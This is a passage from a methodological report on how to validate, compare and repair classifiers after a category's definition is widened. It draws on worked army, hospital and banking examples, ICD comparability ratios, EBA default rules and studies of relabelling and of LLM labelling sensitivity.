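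If one team applies the old rule and another applies the new one, differences between the teams will look like differences between the rules. It's better for each team to label half the cases under each rule. Anyone who labels the same case twice should wait some time between the two, or they may try to make their labels consistent.

Random labeling mistakes can make a redefinition look larger than it is. Suppose the army labels 1,000 people drawn at random, of whom 10 are core cases and 30 are added cases, and analysts make random mistakes 2% of the time under each rule. About 48 people will appear to be added cases, but 19 of these will be mistakes. A purely wider definition can't drop anyone, so the roughly 19 people who appear to be dropped must also be mistakes. If mistakes are equally common under both rules, subtracting 19 from 48 gives 29, close to the true 30.

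Mamaev and colleagues compared two definitions of protest. The 2024 definition is stricter and leaves out most labour strikes, such as nurses picketing their hospital. Under it, Gemma changed 264 of 3,249 texts from "include" to "exclude" and only 10 the other way. Claude Sonnet 5 changed 309 texts from "include" to "exclude" and 14 the other way, yet its total share of protests fell by only 1.7 percentage points. The total reflects little of this change because Sonnet also moved about 240 more texts from "indeterminate" to "include" than in the opposite direction.

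When a language model does the labelling, the sample needs another control, because rewording a definition can change the labels even if its meaning stays the same. Mamaev and colleagues therefore also gave the models paraphrases of the same definition. For protests, paraphrasing changed 5.6% of Gemma's labels on average, and switching from the 2021 definition to the 2024 one changed 9.7%. Without the paraphrases, someone might have attributed the whole 9.7% to the change in meaning.

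This kind of test also needs plenty of cases on which the two definitions disagree. *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* (2026) points out that on ordinary tasks a model can score well without using the definition, because the label's name already indicates the answer. Core cases can't reveal whether the model used the definition, since their correct label is the same under both versions.

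A program can calculate the new label for some stored records, such as payments above a new limit. Lamaakal separates these from ambiguous records and sends only a selection of the ambiguous ones to human labellers.

### Pinterest's two sets of labels

*Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) describes a bridge sample for Pinterest's content rules, a "golden set" of items that specialists have labelled. When a policy changes, the specialists relabel the set under the new policy, and a diagram shows how many items moved between labels, so staff can see the effect of the change before anyone adjusts the classifiers. The set deliberately contains many rare and difficult items, so the share of items that change label in it is not the share that would change across the whole site.

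Pinterest then grades its human moderators and language models only against the new labels. Tian and colleagues think this is enough to detect a decline, because a labeller that has become worse at applying the rules that still hold will do worse overall. That is true only if the labeller hasn't improved on anything else. The army's retrained model does better overall but misses more core cases. Pinterest already has both labels for every item in its golden set, so it could report results for core and added cases separately without more labelling.

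### How many cases to label

Suppose the army draws 400 of the 34,600 people whom its retrained model flags and labels them under both definitions. It should find about 81 core cases, 208 added cases and 111 people outside both definitions. The share of core cases is about 20%, and chance would usually move it by no more than four percentage points:

1.96 × √(0.20 × 0.80 / 400) = 0.039

Under the old model, 51% of flagged people were core cases, so the sample leaves no real doubt that a flag now means something different. Even 100 labels would be enough to show this, since the margin of error would be about eight points.

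Missed cases are much harder to find. The retrained model leaves 965,400 people unflagged, and 3,000 of them (0.3%) are core cases. A random sample of 400 unflagged people would contain about one core case, and 29% of such samples would contain none. Finding none would be consistent with up to about 7,200 missed core cases. The army would have to label about 20,000 people to estimate the number to within 25%.

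It can do better by using the scores to choose whom to label. A core case that both models flag, or both miss, makes no difference to which model finds more of them. Only people flagged by one model and not the other matter. Suppose these groups look like this:

| Who flags them | People | Core cases | Core cases expected among 200 labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the old model | 4,800 | 1,400 | 58 |
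| Only the retrained model | 23,600 | 400 | 3 or 4 |

If the army labels 200 people from each group and scales up the results, it will estimate that retraining lost about 1,400 core cases and gained about 400, a net loss of 1,000, give or take about 500. A random sample of 400 unflagged people would reveal almost nothing about this loss.

This design can't show how many core cases both models miss. To estimate that, the army could sample people just below the two thresholds more heavily than people with very low scores, and weight each person by the number of people they represent. But if it samples only one in 10,000 of the people with very low scores, a single core case in that sample will add 10,000 to the estimate.

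These weights are reliable only if the army chose the sampling probabilities itself. *proxymate* (Darmon, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) describes software that Meta uses to check stand-in measures, and gives the example of a review queue that contains too many flagged posts. Reviewers can correct for this exactly if they know how posts entered the queue. If they have to guess, the weights can be unstable, and sometimes no weighting can repair the sample.

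### Groups whose status is already known

A *known-groups comparison* tests a score on groups of people who are known from other evidence to differ in what the score is meant to measure. The army might take 200 captured fighters, 200 ambulance drivers with no role in fighting and 200 shopkeepers, none of whom were in the training data. Before looking at the scores, it would write down that fighters should score far above the drivers and shopkeepers if the score still measures whether someone fights for the group.

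Suppose the old model flags 160 fighters, 20 ambulance drivers and one shopkeeper, while the retrained model flags 140, 120 and two. Both models separate fighters from shopkeepers, so comparing only those two groups would not reveal the change. The count for ambulance drivers shows that the retrained score no longer distinguishes fighting from other paid work. Groups that resemble the added cases are therefore the most useful to include in validation.

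The comparison takes little work, but clear cases are usually easier to classify than typical ones, and captured fighters may differ from those who haven't been caught. The result shows whether the score separates these groups, but it doesn't measure how accurate the score is for everyone else.

### Equal cases with unequal scores

Different groups may get different scores because they really differ. Confused patients might be more dangerous than others, for example, and then a classifier ought to flag more of them. A test has *measurement invariance* if people with the same level of the construct have the same chance of each score, whatever group they belong to. For the hospital's flag, this means:

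P(flag∣dangerousness, group) = P(flag∣dangerousness)

In exams, psychologists look for *differential item functioning*, which occurs when people of equal ability from different groups have different chances of answering a question correctly. The hospital can treat the flag as the question. A panel first rates how dangerous patients proved to be, using evidence such as injuries they caused after discharge. The hospital then compares patients with the same rating:

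| Danger rating | Confused patients flagged | Other patients flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 30 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Medium | 45 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| High | 75 of 100 | 60 of 100 |

The *Mantel–Haenszel* method combines such comparisons into a single ratio. Because the groups are all the same size, the ratio is 150 flags to 100, or 1.5. Among equally dangerous patients, the classifier flags those who are confused 1.5 times as often as those who are not, so something besides dangerousness affects the flag. If the ratio for the old classifier on the same patients is close to 1, the retraining introduced the difference.

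The ratings need to be independent of the new definition. If the panel counted threats as a sign of danger, it would rate many confused patients higher, and the table might no longer show the difference.

Yue and Vance ran a check with the same logic. They took replies that at least 20 people had rated and compared those with exactly the same votes. Among these, a labeller that responds only to what the raters saw in a reply should be just as likely to flag the reply whether or not it flagged the comment above. The ratio of the two flagging rates was 1.00 for a single human rater, 1.11 for Haiku and as high as 1.45 for one of the older classifiers.

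Darmon and colleagues recommend checking a measure within subgroups, then checking whether its relation to the real outcome holds across places and periods. They describe six uses at Meta in detail, and in two of them the company rejected every candidate measure.

### Does the score predict the wrong thing better?

A score has *discriminant validity* if it doesn't measure things it is not supposed to measure. Coston's 2026 test checks one part of this by asking whether a score predicts acceptable outcomes better than a forbidden one. For the model that predicted law students' grades, the acceptable outcomes were first-year grades, final grades and passing the bar exam. Coston tested race and gender separately as forbidden outcomes:

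1. For each outcome, use a set of held-out students to turn the model's score into a calibrated probability of that outcome.
2. For every student in another set, calculate the *loss*, a penalty that grows as the probability gets further from what happened.
3. Rank the four losses for each student, and average the rank of the forbidden outcome.
4. Shuffle the losses among the four outcomes within each student many times. If shuffling rarely puts the forbidden outcome so far behind, the model passes.

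The model passed for gender, which was the worst-predicted outcome for 45.7% of students, compared with the 25% expected by chance. It didn't pass for race, which was the best-predicted outcome for 91% of them. A second model, which Coston had trained to hide race, didn't pass either, although both models would have passed without the first step. For the COMPAS reoffending score, the test with race as the forbidden outcome gave a p-value of 0.0255, just above the limit of 0.025.

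A failed validation test is inconclusive because the sample may be too small. Coston recommends collecting more data first and then reconsidering what the model is meant to predict. Adjusting the model until it passes would make the result meaningless.

The hospital could use the test to check whether its retrained score predicts attacks better than it predicts threats alone, but it would have to allow for how common each outcome is. In the army's population, 1% of people are core cases and 3% are added cases. A score that gave everyone these two probabilities would pass the test without distinguishing anyone. On the 96% of people who are neither, its loss would be smaller for core membership than for added membership, because 0.01 is closer to zero than 0.03. Race had the same kind of advantage in the law-school data, because most of the students were white. Testing on equal numbers of core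 and added cases removes this advantage.

### The choice of definition

The army can't show that its new definition is right by labelling more cases. Analysts may agree perfectly that a lorry driver who paid a toll is a member under the new rule, but their agreement shows only that the rule is clear. Hartmann and colleagues make the same point about Perspective. When researchers tested it on labels from the annotation scheme that had produced its training data, good results showed that it followed the scheme, but not that the scheme captured toxicity.

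Human labels also depend on how people collect them. Yue and Vance measured how much more likely a reply is to be toxic when the comment it answers is toxic. The figure was 2.39 times when they used the majority vote of all a comment's raters, but 1.63 times when they used one rater per comment. The results of an audit that treats human labels as the truth therefore depend on how those labels were collected.

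Other evidence can help show whether a definition fits its construct. Jigsaw's definition assumed that toxic comments drive people away. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing toxic posts from people's feeds made them spend less time on social media, which counts against that assumption. If the army followed toll payers for several years and found that almost none of them ever fought, it would have good evidence against treating them as fighters.

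But a commander might reply that the wider category is meant to find the group's sources of money. Mamaev and colleagues observe that the correct definition depends on what one is trying to estimate. The follow-up study would then be irrelevant, and the army would have to decide whether it wants a list of fighters or a list of the people who pay them.

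## Using and repairing a classifier after its category is redefined

Suppose the army widens its definition to cover both fighters and the people who pay them, but its old model finds mostly fighters. The army could keep the model under its old name, move the threshold, recalibrate the scores, retrain on new labels, build separate scores for the two groups, or stop using the model. The best choice depends mainly on how the two groups differ and whether the army would treat them the same way.

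### When one score is enough

A single score makes sense if the user would respond the same way to every member of the category. The easiest repair is then to lower the threshold. This works when the authority has lowered a cut-off and the added cases score just below the core cases. A hospital that bought its software and can't retrain it may have no other option, but it can label some of the newly flagged patients to see whom the lower threshold brings in.

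Recalibration changes the scores but keeps the old ranking. The hospital labels a sample of patients under the new definition, groups them by old score, and replaces each score with the share of that group who now belong to the category. If 28 of 100 patients who scored about 0.10 now count as "violent", 0.10 becomes 0.28. This takes far fewer labels than retraining. It was enough for most of the gestational diabetes models tested in Vienna, but it can't correct a ranking that is wrong under the new definition. Confused patients with an old score of 0.05 would get the same new score as everyone else at 0.05, even if 65% of those confused patients now count as violent.

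Retraining can also fix the ranking. It suits a definition widened to include a kind of case the old rule wrongly left out, such as attacks on other patients. A retrained model may miss core cases that the old one caught, so the hospital should count those misses separately before it switches. The hospital can give core cases more weight in training, but the scores will then need recalibrating before anyone reads them as probabilities.

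### When the user needs two scores, or none

If the hospital would send a nurse to a patient who may attack someone but would only talk to a patient who may make threats, it needs separate scores for attacks and threats. It can train one classifier to predict three outcomes: an attack, threats alone, or neither. Adding the first two probabilities gives the score under the wider definition. Staff must record which outcome occurred for each patient, and predictions of threats may be poor until the hospital has enough examples.

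If the hospital keeps the old model, it has a score for core cases but none for added ones. This is reasonable if only core cases ever justified the action, or while staff collect new labels. The screen should then show something like "likely to attack someone within 30 days" instead of "violent". Staff also have to keep recording attacks separately so that someone can check whether the model still works.

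Withdrawing a classifier is the right choice when its mistakes are grave and nobody can show what a flag now means. If an army used flags to choose whom to bomb, and the share of fighters among flagged people fell from 51% to 20%, recalibrating the model wouldn't justify that use. Even at 51%, it would be hard to defend. In less deadly settings, withdrawal may make decisions worse, because staff go back to their own judgement.

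The table gives a reasonable starting point for each kind of widening:

| How the category widened | Same action for all members | Different actions |
|---|---|---|
| A lower cut-off | Recalibrate and reset the threshold | Predict the underlying number and act at two cut-offs |
| A kind of case wrongly left out | Relabel and retrain | Separate scores |
| A weaker connection | Retrain only if the weakest tie justifies the action | Keep the old model for core cases and build another, with its own name, for the rest |
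| Weaker evidence of the same membership | Give weakly supported labels less weight in training | Show the strength of the evidence beside the score |

### Joining old figures to new ones

Whatever the owner does with the model, someone will want to compare figures from before and after the redefinition. Health statisticians have long faced this problem, because a new revision of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD) changes how they count causes of death about every 10 to 20 years. The United States moved from the ninth revision to the tenth in 1999.

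To measure the effect, Anderson, Miniño and colleagues (2001), in *Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD–9 and ICD–10*, used 1,852,671 death certificates from 1996 that had a cause of death under each revision. This is a bridge sample on a national scale. For each cause they calculated a *comparability ratio*:

comparability ratio = deaths under the new revision / deaths under the old revision

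The old rules assigned 17,791 of these deaths to septicemia (blood poisoning) and the new rules assigned 21,258, a ratio of 1.19. *Comparability ratio* (2026), from the CDC, the American public health agency, gives final ratios that include 1.58 for Alzheimer disease, 0.70 for influenza and pneumonia, and 1.00 for suicide. Fewer deaths are assigned to pneumonia because the tenth revision treats it as a consequence of many more conditions, so coders more often choose the other condition as the underlying cause.

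To compare 1998 with 1999, a statistician multiplies the 1998 figure by the comparability ratio. In the Wisconsin Department of Health Services' *ICD-10/ICD-9 Comparability Ratio Table*, this raises the number of septicemia deaths for 1998 from a little under 320 to 379, compared with 376 recorded in 1999. Without the adjustment, deaths would appear to have risen by about 18%.

A ratio describes only the net change, so it can be 1.00 even when equal numbers of cases have moved into and out of the category, as Anderson and colleagues point out. The CDC also warns that a ratio for the whole population may not suit groups defined by age, race or sex, because their causes of death differ. Differences between groups can be large, as in the invented hospital example. Widening "violent" to include threats doubles the number of violent patients overall, but the ratio is 0.40/0.30 = 1.3 for patients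 with an earlier assault and 0.65/0.05 = 13 for confused patients. The hospital also can't use the ratio to correct individual scores, because doubling a score of 0.80 gives 1.6, which isn't a probability.

The 1996 sample also had a weakness that a classifier's owner could easily repeat. Coding software rejected about a fifth of the year's certificates, more than 450,000, and staff had coded only 13,703 of them by hand in time for the study. Anderson and colleagues thought the missing certificates were unlikely to seriously bias most ratios, and they excluded causes that the sample clearly covered poorly. But if a hospital bridged only the records its software could handle, it might leave out many of the cases on which the two definitions disagree.

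### How banks repaired their default models

Statisticians can adjust a total and stop there, but banks had to repair models that determine how much capital they hold. The EBA's *Guidelines on the application of the definition of default* (2017) gave European banks until January 2021 to adopt a common, more detailed definition. Banks that use their own risk models had to:

1. Apply the new definition to their historical data where possible.
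2. Work out how the change affected every risk estimate and the capital they needed.
3. Add a "margin of conservatism" to allow for errors caused by mixing definitions in the historical data.

Each bank's internal validation staff had to verify the changes, and the bank then had to notify its supervisor or get approval, depending on the type of change. Banks had to add data under the new definition to their estimates as it accumulated, and keep reviewing the margin until their data covered a long enough period under a single definition.

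Applying a new definition to old data takes detailed records. The European Central Bank (ECB, 2026), which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, requires banks to count the exact number of consecutive days on which a borrower owes a material overdue amount. A consumer's overdue amount is material if it exceeds both €100 and 1% of their total debt to the bank. The ECB doesn't accept three missed monthly payments as a substitute for 90 days. A bank that has recorded only the number of missed payments therefore can't tell exactly which past borrowers would be in default under today's definition.

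The EBA's *Guidelines on PD and LGD estimation* (2017) distinguish developing a model from calibrating it, and a change of definition may require either. Management Solutions' *Consultation on revised guide to internal models*, a consultancy's summary, describes a test that a draft of the ECB's guide proposed for deciding which is needed. The bank counts past defaults under the new definition and checks whether its model still separates risky borrowers from safe ones. If it does, recalibration may be enough, but if it doesn't, the bank has to redevelop the model as well. A hospital or a platform could use the same test.

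The margin of conservatism that banks use is harder to apply to an army's classifier. Suppose 1.0% of a bank's borrowers defaulted each year under the old definition, and the bank estimates that the new one raises this rate by 10% to 30%. It can plan for 1.3%, because holding too much capital is usually a safer mistake than holding too little. An army can't err safely in either direction, because raising everyone's score to allow for uncertainty would flag more civilians, and lowering it would miss more fighters.

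The cost of repair can also be an argument against changing a definition. When a bank eases the terms of a loan for a borrower in financial difficulty, the loan counts as in default if it loses more than 1% of its present value. In its *Guidelines on amending Guidelines on the application of the definition of default* (2026), the EBA considered raising this limit to 5%. For scale, waiving a year's interest on a loan at 4% reduces its present value by about 4%.

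The EBA kept the 1% limit. Its main argument was that a borrower who needs a larger concession probably has lasting problems, so the default is genuine even if the borrower later recovers. It also said that banks would have to recalibrate their models after any change, which might cost too much for the flexibility gained. That cost is a fair consideration when a definition works tolerably well, but it would be a poor reason to keep a definition that picks out the wrong people.

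### Relabelling only the affected records

Lamaakal's method, published in August 2026, is designed to reduce the work these repairs take. It breaks each rule into conditions joined by AND, OR and NOT, finds the conditions that changed, and checks whether an unchanged condition is enough to determine a record's label. Suppose a bank's rule for suspicious payments is "sent abroad AND above 5,000", and the bank lowers the limit to 3,000. Domestic payments are still outside the category, whatever their size, so the program can skip them.

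The program applies the new rule to the remaining records. It then adjusts the existing model using the records whose labels changed, together with a sample of those that certainly kept their labels, so that the model doesn't lose what it had correctly learned. Lamaakal tested this on simulated mobile payments, census records, network traffic and a collection of scientific papers:

| Method | Accuracy under the new rule | Records reprocessed | Time |
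|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the old model | 82.7% | 0% | – |
| Reprocess randomly chosen records | 88.8% | 14.7% | 210 seconds |
| Reprocess records the change could affect | 92.3% | 14.7% | 179 seconds |
| Relabel everything and retrain | 92.8% | 100% | 993 seconds |

The method came within half a percentage point of the accuracy of full relabelling, in less than a fifth of the time. In theory it should reconsider every record whose label changes, but in these tests it reconsidered 94.6% of them. Lamaakal also constructed the rule changes for these tests, and overall accuracy doesn't show whether the repaired models started missing core cases.

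How much relabeling can be avoided depends on the form of the change. When the hospital changes its rule from "attacks someone" to "attacks OR threatens someone", the patients who attacked someone keep their label. But they are only 10% of patients, and the other 90% have to be checked for threats. If the records have a field for threats, a program can do this in moments. If threats appear only in handwritten notes, someone has to read the notes and decide which remarks count.

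When choosing which unclear records to send to human labellers, Lamaakal favours those whose new label is hardest to predict. With a limit of 32 labels, this gave an average F1 score of 0.892, compared with 0.858 for choosing uncertain cases from all records. The method saves little labelling work when a revision affects most records, or when the owner has not kept track of why each one got its label.

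### Label new cases or relabel old ones?

When people do the labelling, relabelling old records may not be the best use of their time. In *Continual Learning with Evolving Class Ontologies* (2022), Lin, Pathak and colleagues asked what a team with a fixed labelling budget should do when its categories become more detailed. In one test, they first sorted photographs of living things into 123 orders (broad groups) and later into 810 species. The team could either label 50,000 new photographs by species or relabel the 50,000 old ones.

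With the better training method, a model trained only on the new photographs reached 73.6% accuracy, and one trained only on the relabelled photographs reached 71.3%. With another method, the two were almost equal. The main advantage of labelling new photographs was that the team still had the old ones, with their old labels. The label "beetle" doesn't identify the species, but it rules out every butterfly. When Lin and colleagues used the old labels this way, accuracy rose to 84.3%, compared with 84.5% for a model trained on species labels for all 100,000 photographs.

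They studied categories that split, whereas a wider definition combines cases. But if a hospital predicts whether a patient will attack someone, only make threats, or do neither, the old "no" category splits in two. An old "yes" still means that the patient attacked someone, and an old "no" is still useful for training because it rules out an attack. Each new three-way label also shows how the patient would be labeled under both definitions, so the hospital gets a bridge sample without extra work.

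This approach assumes that the old labels are correct and that the new definition still includes every old member. Lin and colleagues also tested it on street scenes, where some old categories had merged instead of splitting. There, using the relationships between old and new labels in this way did no better than training on both sets of labels. They assumed that old images are as hard to label as new ones. That is wrong when a program can relabel a stored payment with almost no effort, and it may be wrong for the hospital, which has to wait 30 days to label a new patient.

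### Keeping a record of the definition

All these repairs are easier if the owner knows which definition produced each number. A useful label would be "violent: yes, under version 2, because of a threat", with the date and the name of whoever decided. The reason is as important as the version, because it lets the hospital separate core cases from added ones later. The owner should also record the version of the model and of the definition it learned from with each score, and the definition behind the test labels with each validation report. A report that gives only "precision 70%" could describe the army's old model under the new definition or a much better model under the old one.

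Detailed records also make it possible to redraw old categories. For several causes of death, the CDC recalculated rates for 1980 to 1998 by choosing ninth-revision codes that better match the tenth revision's categories. It could do this because the original codes were more detailed than the published categories. The ECB expects banks to be able to trace the history, processing and location of the data they use in their models.

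Old versions may become useful again if an authority reverses its decision. Lamaakal stores each rule with the records it affected and the model fitted to it. When a rule returned after two others had replaced it, the repaired model came within 0.9 percentage points of its original accuracy.

### When a change needs permission

In the United States, medical device makers generally have to submit a new marketing application if a software change could significantly alter a device's safety or effectiveness, according to McDermott+'s *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Devices*. Retraining a sepsis alarm on a different definition of sepsis could have such an effect, since it may change which patients set off the alarm.

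Manufacturers can avoid a new application for each change by getting a plan authorised in advance. The Food and Drug Administration's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains how. The exemption applies to changes the plan covers, according to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, a summary by the law firm Ballard Spahr. A manufacturer can plan for regular retraining on new patients much more easily than for a definition that a medical panel has not yet written.
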